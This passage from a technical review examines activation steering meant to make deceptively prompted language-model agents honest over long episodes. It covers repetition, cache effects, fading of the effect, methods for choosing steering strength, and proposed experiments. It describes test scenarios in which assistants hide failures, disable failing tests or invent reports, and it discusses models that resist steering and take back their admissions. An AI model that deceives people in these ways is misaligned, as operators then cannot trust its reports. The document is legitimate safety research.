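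Malformed calls are the easiest errors to prevent, because a server can block any token that would break the required format. Casey and colleagues did this in their live games by turning the game's JSON format into a grammar that constrained the model's output. The near absence of malformed replies in those games is therefore weak evidence of how well a steered model keeps to a format without such help. They also replayed a recorded 40-turn game at every steering strength with no parsing failures, but an agent with a 97% success rate per call would get through 40 calls without an error 30% of the time.

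The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant, but it may rise as faulty text accumulates in the transcript. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first call to 5% at the fiftieth. In a five-call test, 94% of runs would be error-free. Extrapolating to 50 calls would predict 56%, but the true figure would be 22%.

### Steered text in the transcript

Text that an agent writes while steered can harm later turns even after the operator switches the steering off. If the agent writes a wrong storage path into its notes, it may rely on that path in later steps. Repeated text can also lead to more repetition, because language models tend to continue patterns in the prompt.

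Herbster and colleagues measured repetition in multi-turn conversations between two copies of the same model. One copy played the assistant, with a malicious system prompt and steering on all tokens, and the other played the user, without steering.

Their honesty test used 20 scenarios of five turns each. The assistant was responsible for a failure with several parts, and its system prompt told it to admit as little as possible. In some scenarios it had published a live access key or disabled failing tests. Others were based on scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The user followed a script that asked about one hidden part of the failure each turn, and pressed further if the assistant played it down. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns, in which the simulated user was emotionally overwhelmed and the malicious prompt made the assistant dismissive.

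The researchers used these measures of repetition between turns:

- The sentence reuse rate is the share of sentences in a reply that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn. A separate model called SBERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a sentence counts as reused if its cosine similarity to any earlier one exceeds 0.8.
- Cross-turn 4-gram repetition is the share of distinct four-word sequences in a reply that also appeared in an earlier turn.

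For example, an agent writes "I was unable to download the inspection file" and later "I was unable to download the new file". Three of the five four-word sequences in the later sentence also occur in the earlier one, so its 4-gram repetition is 60%. If the agent had instead written "The download of the inspection file failed", its 4-gram repetition would have been 0%, but the sentence measure might have detected the similar meaning.

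Both measures tend to rise during any conversation, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. Herbster and colleagues therefore plotted them beside the same measures for unsteered models. They also measured the share of four-word sequences that repeat within a single reply. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Measure | Honesty, 5 turns | Compassion, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, fixed-strength | Held | Declined |
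| Coherence, both gated rules | Held | Held |
| Most repetition between turns | Fixed-strength | Fixed-strength |
| Least repetition between turns | Steer-to-mirror | Steer-to-mirror |
| Repetition within a reply, fixed-strength | Below 5% | Rose from about 4% to 18% |

In the honesty test, the model repeated itself about as much under steer-to-mirror as it did unsteered with an honest prompt. Steer-to-target was between the other two rules in both tests.

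Some repetition is appropriate in an honest agent, which should give the same answer each time a user asks whether the download failed. But in this test each turn concerned a different part of the failure, so a reused sentence was less likely to answer the new question. The fixed rule's extra repetition is therefore a drawback. The coherence ratings did not reflect it, because a reply can be fluent and well structured even if it mostly repeats the previous one.

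Differences between the tests may explain why conversations stayed coherent under honesty steering but not under compassion steering. The honesty test stopped after five turns, while the compassion test ran for ten and used a different vector, layer and coefficient. The user in the honesty test followed a script that kept bringing the conversation back to the subject. The simulated user in the compassion test had more freedom, so it could respond to the assistant's deteriorating text and make it worse. An agent's environment can have the same effect, for example when a malformed call fills the transcript with error messages.

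Under the fixed rule in the compassion results, the distance between the assistant's activations and the normal range for compassionate text was large from the start and stayed roughly constant. Because the push on each reply did not grow, the decline in coherence probably came from what had accumulated in the context.

These measures would need adjusting for agents, whose tool calls repeat the same names and brackets by design. An operator could apply them only to the agent's reasoning and messages, and separately count how often the agent repeats a call with the same arguments after getting the same result.

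Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, used the sentence reuse rate in ten-turn conversations. They steered Qwen3-14B and two Llama models towards one side or the other of a conflict between values, such as independence against security. Their coherence judge saw the earlier turns as well as the current reply. They chose the smallest coefficient with a clear effect, but steering the activations still made coherence break down in some directions and not in others. None of the directions was for honesty, but the result is a reason not to estimate the damage from steering towards honesty using tests that steer towards deception.

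### Steered states in the KV cache

Diancheng Kang and colleagues argue in *Prompt–Activation Duality* (May 2026) that the KV cache makes a small disturbance grow. Their project page, *Improving Activation Steering*, describes experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with persona vectors, which give a model a particular character. Steering that looked good in a single turn made replies less and less coherent as the conversation went on. When they used a prompt to produce the persona instead, coherence remained stable under the same protocol.

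The control conversation, which used a prompt instead of steering, stayed stable, so length alone isn't enough to cause the decline. But the control had neither steered states in its cache nor text written under steering, and either could explain the difference.

With a constant vector, each token's stored keys and values stay unchanged, so they don't get worse with every turn, although the word "contamination" may suggest otherwise. Instead, the amount of steered material that each new token can attend to grows. On the tenth turn, a new token may draw on nine steered replies as well as the shift applied to the token itself.

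Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, in which the cache persisted for 20 turns. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five topics, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, with 30 conversations per method. A judge rated fluency from 0 to 2. The table counts a reply as fluent if it scored at least 1, so the failures are replies that were incomprehensible, repetitive or highly unnatural. "Early" and "late" are averages over the first three and last three turns.

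| Method | Fluent, early | Fluent, late | Fluent and on topic, early | Fluent and on topic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| System prompt | 100% | 100% | 91% | 71% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 98% | 83% | 93% | 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 83% | 76% | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 65% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
| Representation engineering | 39% | 6% | 15% | 2% |

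The two unsteered conditions support the result of Kang and colleagues' control, with a different model and twice as many turns. The table also shows that measuring only the target of the steering can be misleading. With contrastive activation addition, the share of replies that mentioned the topic fell only from 51% to 50%, while the share of fluent replies fell by four fifths.

But reusing steered states doesn't always lead to collapse. Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, also reused them and still produced fluent text in 83% of late replies. Contrastive activation addition and representation engineering used the same code to add their vectors, so the methods differed mainly in the vector and its strength. Xenos and colleagues chose the strengths using only the first turn. Contrastive activation addition already produced many broken replies at the start, so its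 later collapse may partly reflect a poor starting point. Honesty steering at the settings Herbster and colleagues chose starts from much better text.

The method of Xenos and colleagues tries to remove accidental ingredients from the vector:

**v** = **P**(**μ**ₜ − **μ**_G)

Here **μ**ₜ is the average activation for the target concept, and **μ**_G is the mean of these averages across all concepts in the data. The projection **P** keeps only directions along which the target's activations vary widely and those of the other concepts do not. This removes differences in subject or writing style that all the concepts share. In a single-turn test, the researchers deliberately took about 90% of the training examples from one subject area. The method lost 12% of its usual score, compared with 46% for a vector without the projection.

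An honesty vector could contain unintended concepts of this kind. For example, one built from admissions of failure might carry an apologetic tone, and 20 turns of steering would fill the transcript with apologies. Xenos and colleagues got most of the benefit of filtering with only five to ten other concepts, so filtering an honesty vector would not require much extra data. They also tested a truthfulness vector, but only in single replies, where it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 51.8 to 80.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

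### Steering through attention

Kang and colleagues' solution starts from the fact that prompts can control behaviour for many turns without this damage. A system prompt acts through attention. For the current token, the output of an attention head is a weighted sum of the values of the tokens it attends to:

**o** = Σⱼ aⱼ**v**ⱼ

Here aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, and **v**ⱼ is that token's value. The part of the sum that comes from the tokens of the system prompt is the prompt's direct contribution. Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD) tries to reproduce this type of influence:

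1. It extracts steering signals from what system prompts contribute to self-attention.
2. While the model generates text, it adds these signals at the attention stage. Standard steering adds a larger vector to the residual stream after each layer has combined its attention output with the output of its feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately.
3. A gate controls the intervention token by token.
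4. The later layers process and integrate the smaller change, much as they would process the influence of a real prompt.

With persona vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average drift in coherence was −18.6 with standard steering and −1.9 with GCAD. GCAD also raised trait expression on the tenth turn from 78.0% to 93.1%, so it did not improve coherence by steering less effectively. *Improving Activation Steering* also reports that later layers counteracted standard steering, while GCAD's changes passed through the model more smoothly.

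With GCAD, the model still reuses steered states because the cache stores keys and values computed after the intervention. The disturbance in them is smaller, however. The results therefore support a gentler intervention at a different place in the model, but they don't show how much of the original damage came from the cache. They also don't show which change helped most, because GCAD changes the site of the steering, its size and the choice of tokens all at once.

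The method is appealing for honesty because an honest system prompt produced better ratings than any steering rule in tests by Herbster and colleagues. A signal extracted from that prompt's effect on attention might keep some of the prompt's advantages. The method would still need testing with another instruction that pushes the model to lie, because the persona experiments included no opposing instruction.

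### What re-encoding the transcript removes

Whether re-encoding the transcript at every turn removes steered states depends on which tokens the hook covers and on whether the operator changes the steering:

| Steering setup | Earlier replies with a reused cache | Earlier replies after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, constant strength | Steered | Steered in the same way |
| Generated tokens only | Steered | Unsteered |
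| All tokens, but the operator has switched steering off | Steered | Unsteered |
| All tokens, but the operator has changed the strength | Steered at the old strength | Steered at the new strength |

In every row the words of the transcript stay the same, including any errors, loops or false statements.

The first row covers the best honesty settings that Herbster and colleagues found, so re-encoding would add computation without removing any steered states. The same is true of the gated rules, because the gate selects the same tokens when the preceding text and the steering are the same. Re-encoding removes steered states only when the operator steers just the generated tokens, which gave a much smaller gain in honesty.

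In the tests of refusal and sycophancy vectors, Pinto re-encoded the transcript at every turn. The same reasoning limits what this could exclude, because the hook acted at every token position and so each re-encoding steered the agent's earlier replies again. Re-encoding guards against states left over from a different setting and rules out faults in cache handling, but it doesn't test how the agent would behave if its earlier replies were unsteered.

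A direct experiment could separate the effects of text and states. A researcher would steer an agent for 20 turns, then turn the steering off and continue from these starting points:

- the steered transcript with its original cache
- the same transcript, re-encoded without steering
- a transcript of the same task in which an unsteered model wrote the replies.

The original cache and the re-encoded transcript cover the same words, so any difference between them would come from the steered states. Any difference between the re-encoded transcript and the unsteered model's transcript would come from the text. *VERS* describes a similar check of cached states within single answers. Sparse edits at paragraph breaks did not build up there, but honesty steering changes far more tokens.

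If most of the damage comes from the text, the operator has to edit the transcript. The surrounding software could remove the agent's private notes from earlier turns, delete repeated passages or replace old turns with a summary. But private notes may contain information the agent needs later, and a summary written by the steered model could repeat its mistakes.

### The longest honesty-steered episode

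The longest published episode with an honesty vector appears to be the 40-turn game that Casey and colleagues replayed with Qwen3.6-27B and steer-to-target. At α = 36, a loop in the agent's private thoughts recurred in 14 consecutive turns. This is the clearest example of steered text affecting later turns in an honesty-steered agent. It is also an extreme case of correlated errors, since one faulty reply led to many more.

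The replay does not show whether an unsteered model would have continued the loop given the same transcript. Casey and colleagues could test this by restarting the game just after the loop first appears, with steering switched off and the history re-encoded.

The live games were much shorter, with six or seven model calls each. Herbster and colleagues don't report the number of turns in their Among Us games, which may have lasted longer.

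Forty turns is more than the average of 28 in the *Interlock* runs, but a replay is easier than a real task of that length. The agent wrote new replies, but the events of the game came from the recording, so a bad decision on turn 5 couldn't leave the agent in a worse position on turn 30. In real work, deleting the wrong file or messaging the wrong person could cause problems many turns later.

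## Whether the honesty effect fades over a long context

Steering can also fail while the agent stays fluent, if the honesty effect wears off over a long episode. With the same vector still applied, an agent might truthfully report a failed download on turn 5 but invent a storage path on turn 50.

The honesty effect could fade for several reasons. The activations could grow, which would make a steering vector of fixed length relatively smaller. The transcript could accumulate material that favours deception, or the steering direction could change its meaning during the conversation. The model could also react to its own steered output and correct it.

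### Growing activations

If activations grew by half over an episode, a steering vector of fixed size would be a third smaller relative to them. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that activations grow from layer to layer and that their average length differs between models. This matters when an operator chooses which layer to steer, but it doesn't show that activations grow from turn to turn. Pinto's agents are weak evidence against growth between turns, since the vector's contribution did not shrink over the episode.

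An operator can avoid the problem by scaling each push to the length of the activation, as Xenos and colleagues did. With their method, the share of replies on the target topic rose from 95% to 98% over 20 turns, while a system prompt became less effective in the same test. One likely reason is that the prompt gets further away as the context grows, while the hook acts on every new token. But the follow-up questions were neutral and did little to work against the steering, so this was an easier test than steering an agent under pressure to lie.

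### Context that favours deception

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for that case. They treat examples in the prompt and steering as two pushes on the same quantity, the log-odds that a model shows a certain behaviour:

log-odds = b + am + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect per unit of strength. N is the number of examples in the context, and γ and k set how quickly their influence grows. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The examples' total influence still keeps growing as more are added, while steering adds the same amount however long the context is.

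The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath, and steered it towards or away from that persona. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that weren't used to fit the formula. It also predicted how many answers would make the model adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

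In an invented example, the log-odds of deception start at −2, γ is 1 and k is 0.5:

| Amount that honesty steering subtracts | Deceptive examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 36 |

The vector delays the switch to deception but doesn't rule it out, and near the tipping point a few more examples can change behaviour sharply. But the formula holds only over a moderate range of strengths, and honesty steering may well use strengths outside that range.

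It is also unclear what would count as an example in an agent's transcript. A 404 error gives the agent an opportunity to lie, but it isn't an example of lying. A closer match would be a series of false reports that other agents or software accepted, or a form that rejects every status except "complete". The argument also works in the other direction, because each truthful report by a steered agent is an example of honesty. Early text can affect an agent many steps later. In a maze task without steering, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that the quality of the first 4 steps in the context strongly affected performance over the next 60.

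The gated rules should resist this kind of pressure better than a fixed vector, because they steer more strongly on more dishonest tokens. That advantage depends on the projection still measuring honesty late in the episode.

### A direction that changes its meaning

That assumption can fail for a related concept. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. Some training prompts told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth, so the direction the classifier learned had to track whether an answer was true instead of whether the model was expected to give it.

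The researchers then replayed conversations written in advance. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers about chakras lay further towards the "factual" side than true ones, although answers to general science questions had hardly moved. The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies argued over whether they were conscious, the projections flipped whenever the speaker changed. A story presented as fiction had much less effect.

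The effect of steering could also reverse. For this test, Lampinen and colleagues used a direction from the token just before the answer, which normally pushed the model towards "yes". Steering with it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after a conversation about consciousness.

This is the closest evidence that an honesty vector could stop tracking honesty, but it concerns factuality, which is different from honesty, and the researchers tried only a few conversations. A reversal would be especially harmful with a gated rule, which would leave dishonest tokens alone and push honest ones toward dishonesty. Tests on small models may miss the problem, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma changed little.

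### Models that correct themselves

A model can also recover mid-answer from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders and set the strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100.

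In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers. Twenty-six internal features were associated with these corrections. Switching them off cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity produced no reduction.

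These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss silent recoveries. Even a rare recovery could matter for an agent. If each of 40 replies had an independent 3.8% chance of containing a recovery, 79% of episodes would contain at least one.

A model can restart its answer just from reading off-topic text, without sensing the steering vector, though continued steering hinders correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's attempts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

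After a steered model corrected itself, it tended to stay on topic. On a separate relevance scale, its continuations scored 54.5 after its own correction, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 with no such passage. The correction seems to help the model resist the steering, but the researchers don't yet know how.

Resistance to an honesty vector would be worse, because the model would relapse into deception. Such resistance is probably rarer than 3.8% under ordinary prompts, because an honest reply stays on topic and contains no obvious digression for the model to correct. Honesty is also abstract, and McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal.

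Resistance is more plausible when the model is instructed to deceive, because admitting failure then conflicts with the task. The model may read its own admission and try to take it back. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. An operator's instruction to stick to a cover story might also encourage the model to correct itself, in this case by retracting admissions. The researchers list steering towards honesty-related concepts as an open question, and Llama-3.3-70B is one of the two models with a published honesty vector.

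### Fifty paragraphs without fading

The best evidence that a fixed direction can keep working comes from *VERS*, the study of a vector that suppresses expressed doubt. In an early test, Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break while it solved 120 mathematics problems, most of them school arithmetic. The table shows the share of paragraphs that opened with doubt:

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
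|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length, so the text showed no sign of gradual breakdown.

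This is a favourable test for persistence, because the hook acts immediately before the word that Vitenko counts. It shows that the fiftieth steering intervention works as well as the first, but not that an intervention at one paragraph still has an effect ten paragraphs later.

A second test measured that carry-over. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers to harder questions, totaling 1.93 million tokens, through the model twice, with the steering hook active in only one run. For tokens directly after a steered break, about 1% of the total, the hook changed the probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the KV cache, and for 99.1% of them the probability changed by less than about 20%. Only 30 of these other tokens became more than ten times as likely.

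Both runs contained the same text, so the test isolates the effect of altered states but can't show how much the steered wording influenced what came next.

### Sparse steering and every-token steering

These results look hard to square with cache contamination, the build-up of steered states that Kang and colleagues blame for incoherent conversations. The tests differ in several ways:

| Test | Tokens steered | Length | Effect on the target | Effect on the text |
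|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VERS*, doubt | Paragraph breaks, 3% to 5% of tokens | One answer, up to 50 paragraphs | Steady | Stable |
| Kang and colleagues, personas | Every token | Ten turns | Still 78% on turn 10 | Coherence fell |
| Xenos and colleagues, topics, contrastive activation addition | Every generated token | 20 turns | Steady | Fluency collapsed |
| Xenos and colleagues, topics, their own method | Every generated token | 20 turns | Rose slightly | Fluency fell moderately |

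Infrequent steering better explains the stability in *VERS*. When the hook acts on at most one token in 20, later tokens attend almost entirely to unaltered states, whereas steering every token shifts almost everything the model has written. Gentler steering can't be the explanation, because each added vector was as long as the activation itself, which is very strong.

The choice of layer may matter too, because steering at a later layer leaves fewer layers above it that can read the altered keys and values. Vitenko steered about 70% of the way through the model, and Xenos and colleagues a little under 60%. Honesty vectors act earlier, halfway through Qwen3.6-27B and, with the fixed rule, a third of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. Even a gated honesty rule steers far more than one token in 20. In both the layer and the share of tokens steered, honesty steering is closer to the tests in which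 the text deteriorated.

The comparison is imperfect because the vectors, models and tasks differ, and *VERS* has no multi-turn conversations. A proper test would apply the same vector at both frequencies.

Even a few altered states can affect what a model writes later. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes steering that starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or a few tokens. Across four models and five tasks, this often preserved much of the effect of constant steering and did less damage to general capabilities. It even steered the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning.

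The two findings are compatible if steering has its lasting effect mainly through the text the model writes. Steering at the start can change the opening words, and the model then continues in a similar way. Vitenko's replay held the words constant, so it would have missed this effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* doesn't separate the effect of the changed text from any other lasting effect of steering. An experiment within the network also suggests that the effect of steering doesn't quickly become self-sustaining. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect on simple word tasks unless it came late in the network.

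But altered states probably do matter when they belong to text the model relies on. That would explain why honesty steering works much better when it is also applied to the dishonest prompt.

### When to expect each outcome

The honesty effect is most likely to fade when the steering strength stays constant while the pressure to deceive keeps growing, as in a transcript full of false reports that went unpunished. In a long role-play, the meaning of the steering direction may also change. A schedule like Xie's weakens the steering by design, because it reduces the coefficient as the text grows.

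The effect should persist if the hook still acts at the tokens where the agent decides what to report, and if the direction represents the same thing there as it did in training. Steering only at those tokens might be enough, but the operator would have to know where they are. In the failed download example, the agent could make the decision in its private notes, well before it writes the status record.

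The main risk of steering every token is that its effects build up, but they don't have to keep building up indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that, contrary to the usual expectation, the gap between unsteered models and a reference model did not keep widening over many turns.

### An experiment with an honesty vector

A researcher could separate these outcomes by placing the same type of honesty test early and late in an episode. The agent would work through a long task in which a tool fails at turn 5 and another fails at turn 40, with the order of the two failures varied between runs. At each failure, the researcher would compare four conditions:

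| Condition | Earlier turns | Turn with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unsteered | Unsteered |
| B | Unsteered | Steered |
| C | Steered | Steered |
| D | Steered | Unsteered |

The software would re-encode the whole transcript with the current turn's setting. B and C would then differ only in the text of the earlier turns, as would A and D.

If B's honesty gain over A were smaller at turn 40 than at turn 5, the vector's effect would be weakening as the context grew. Comparing B with C would show how the earlier steered text affects honesty and coherence. If D were more honest than A, the effect would be persisting through the text after steering had ended. Repeating D with its original cache would show how much the altered states contribute.

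The same design could test the possible causes of fading. In one version, the earlier turns would contain false reports that the software accepted. In another, the hook would act only at paragraph breaks and at the start of each message. The researcher would also run a matched random vector, count explicit restarts, and check whether the threshold still separated known honest replies from dishonest ones at turn 40. About 80 runs per condition and turn would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in honest reports from 80% to 60%.

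## How studies choose and report steering coefficients

Any test of an honesty vector in an agent needs a steering coefficient. Researchers usually set a limit on some kind of damage, then use the strongest or most effective coefficient within that limit, which may still cause damage they didn't measure.

### Four selection rules

The table compares four rules. Three come from works on honesty, doubt and the theory of steering strength. The fourth comes from *Neural Procedural Memory*, in which Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steered agents with vectors for task skills built from earlier successful and failed attempts.

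| Source | What the rule aims for | Limit | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | Highest honesty rating | At least 90% of the coherence of an honestly prompted model | Lost knowledge, damage in later turns |
| *VERS* | Fewest tokens | Accuracy loss of at most 2 points on development questions | Losses on harder questions |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Strongest presence of the concept | Below the collapse point, then within a quality budget | Anything outside the chosen quality measure |
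| Zhao and colleagues | Strongest steering | KL divergence at or below a threshold | Whether a change is good or bad |

The limit in Herbster and colleagues, a rating of about 85.5, is just inside the top band of their judge's scale (85 to 100), which stands for highly coherent and fluent text. The limit therefore protects the language well, but it doesn't protect knowledge. On Llama-3.3-70B, an additional limit of 5 points lost on MMLU would have excluded the settings selected for the fixed rule and steer-to-target. It would have kept only steer-to-mirror, which had an honesty rating of 62, compared with 75 and 77 for the other two.

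Herbster and colleagues also seem to have chosen their settings using the same 112 scenarios on which they report results. A full search on Llama covers 3,040 settings (80 layers, 19 combinations of rule and coefficient, and two choices of token positions), and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If ten settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best measured score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Luck can't explain a rise in honesty from 24 to 75, and the gains on MASK were measured on separate questions. But luck could reverse the order of two rules rated 75 and 77.

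Choosing the best coefficient separately for each case can inflate results further. Pinto cites a 2026 paper by Agarwal in which a steering method had a win rate of 71% at the best strength for each pair, but an average effect of −0.004 at one fixed strength. Pinto doesn't try to explain the gap, but notes that the maximum of several noisy estimates is biased upwards.

*VERS* avoids this problem by using separate development questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko screened settings on 200 questions and made the final choice on 400, picking the setting that saved the most tokens among those with an estimated accuracy loss of at most 2 points. Most of the development questions were school arithmetic, and the loss later stayed within 2 points on GSM8K but exceeded that limit on MATH-500 and competition problems.

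The rule also ignored the uncertainty in each estimate. In a later test at half strength, the model lost 1.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.0). The estimate is within a 2-point limit, but the result fails the stricter test that Vitenko applied to final results, which requires the upper end of the interval to be within 2 points.

For the three larger models, Vitenko allowed a loss of at most 1 point and allowed the share of answers that reached the token limit to no more than double. The second condition is useful for agents because it can catch loops before they are common enough to affect average accuracy.

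Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search. The operator first finds the largest coefficient that doesn't make the output collapse, for example by concentrating nearly all the probability on a few tokens. Below that point, the operator looks for the coefficient that gives the strongest presence of the concept within a quality budget, such as a cap on the increase in cross-entropy. The first step saves effort by ruling out coefficients that are too large to work. The result of the second depends on the budget the operator chooses, and average cross-entropy on web text would hardly reflect a few missing brackets in tool calls. Their theory also predicts that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, so no single coefficient would be best for all of them.

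### What KL divergence measures

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the next token, it is:

KL = Σ P(z) · ln[P(z) / P_α(z)]

P(z) is the probability of token z without steering, P_α(z) is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if steering changes none of these probabilities, and it grows as steering lowers the probability of tokens that were likely without it.

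Zhao and colleagues choose the largest candidate coefficient that keeps this divergence at or below a threshold. Their description of the rule doesn't include the candidates or the threshold, so another team couldn't reproduce the choice from it. The formula would allow a new coefficient at every token, but they seem to choose one per prompt, because they list a separate 130-millisecond probe alongside prompt processing in their timings.

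The rule needs no judge model or labelled data, but it treats all changes alike. In this invented example, an agent whose download has failed is about to complete the sentence "The download …":

| Next word | Unsteered | Honest change | Garbled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "succeeded" | 70% | 25% | 55% |
| "failed" | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| A nonsense word | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

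A threshold of 0.3 would reject the honest change and accept the garbled output. Honesty steering is meant to change a lying model's output, so a tight limit on divergence would block much of its intended effect. An operator could instead measure divergence on ordinary text, where the model has no reason to lie. They could also use an honestly prompted model as the reference, as Herbster and colleagues do when they calculate cross-entropy.

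A limit on divergence can also miss damage already in the transcript, because the steered and unsteered models' probabilities both depend on the same preceding text. If a steered agent has fallen into a loop, the unsteered model may also give the next repetition a high probability, so the divergence would be close to zero. Small divergences also add up, so a limit of 0.01 per token allows a total of up to 10 over 1,000 tokens.

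Zhao and colleagues found that steering can help agents in episodes limited to 15 to 50 turns, though they used task-skill vectors, not honesty vectors. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate on household tasks rose from 39.6% to 56.7%, and the average score over four benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 36.3. Contrastive activation addition, which used one fixed vector computed from the entire dataset, lowered the average from 30.6 to 22.8 and the score on a shopping task from 46.3 to 20.7. Because the two methods used different vectors, this comparison doesn't show how much the limit on divergence contributed.

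### One turn or ten

A rule that tests only single replies can select a coefficient that fails later in the episode. Suppose an unsteered model has a coherence rating of 95 and the operator requires at least 90% of that, or 85.5. These ratings are invented:

| α | Honesty, turn 1 | Coherence, turn 1 | Honesty, turn 10 | Coherence, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 94 | 45 | 93 |
| 2 | 62 | 93 | 61 | 90 |
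| 3 | 75 | 90 | 70 | 82 |
| 4 | 81 | 84 | 58 | 60 |

On turn 1, only α = 4 falls below the limit, so a single-turn rule gives α = 3. On turn 10, α = 3 also falls below the limit, so the same rule gives α = 2. Using α = 2 instead of α = 3 lowers honesty on turn 10 by 9 points.

Averaging coherence over the whole conversation could hide a decline in later turns. If coherence at α = 3 falls by the same amount each turn, it averages 86 over ten turns, still above the limit. For an agent, it would be safer to apply the limit to the last few turns or to count the episodes that contain an unusable reply.

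Similarly, steering Llama-3.3-70B with the compassion vector under the fixed rule at α = 2 gave a coherence rating of 87 in single replies, above the test's threshold of about 85, but coherence declined over ten turns. The honesty test lasted only five turns, so it can't rule out a similar decline later.

### Converting between units

Researchers have used honesty vectors with coefficients of 0.5, 5, 16 and 36. These numbers can't be ranked by strength because each one multiplies a different quantity. To compare them, one first has to work out the displacement, the distance that steering moves an activation. If steering adds a vector **v** with coefficient α, the displacement is:

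d = α‖**v**‖

Dividing d by the activation's length ‖**h**‖ gives the relative size of the push, the unit *VERS* uses. The class gap, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the distance between the average honest and dishonest projections. For a push along the honesty direction, dividing d by this gap gives the push's size in class gaps.

The table converts the settings that Herbster and colleagues chose for Qwen3.6-27B into class gaps, using the published projections for layer 32:

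| Rule | α | Token at the dishonest mean | Token just below the threshold | Token at the honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-strength | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Steer-to-target | 36 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Steer-to-mirror | 4 | 4.1 | About 0 | 0 |

Under a gated rule, the amount of steering depends on the token, so a single converted number is not enough. A study would also have to report the share of tokens steered and their average displacement.

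The two scales can disagree. In this invented example, both papers add a vector along the honesty direction:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| α | 8 | 0.5 |
| What α multiplies | A vector of length 2 | The activation's length |
| Activation length | 80 | 40 |
| Class gap | 4 | 5 |
| Displacement | 16 | 20 |
| Displacement in class gaps | 4 | 4 |
| Displacement relative to the activation | 20% | 50% |

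The papers steer equally hard when strength is measured in class gaps, but Paper B steers 2.5 times as hard when strength is measured relative to the size of the activation. The class-gap measure is probably a better guide to the effect on honesty, and the relative measure is probably a better guide to the risk of damage, so both are worth reporting.

Even after conversion, models can respond very differently. Pinto compared six half-effect doses in chat, all for vectors that induce or suppress refusals. The largest was 479 times the smallest in raw units, and still 21.7 times after division by each model's activation length. The first five doses had agreed within a factor of 2.7, but the sixth, for Gemma-3-12B, fell outside that range. Researchers can therefore use a conversion to choose where to start a sweep, but they still need to run the sweep.

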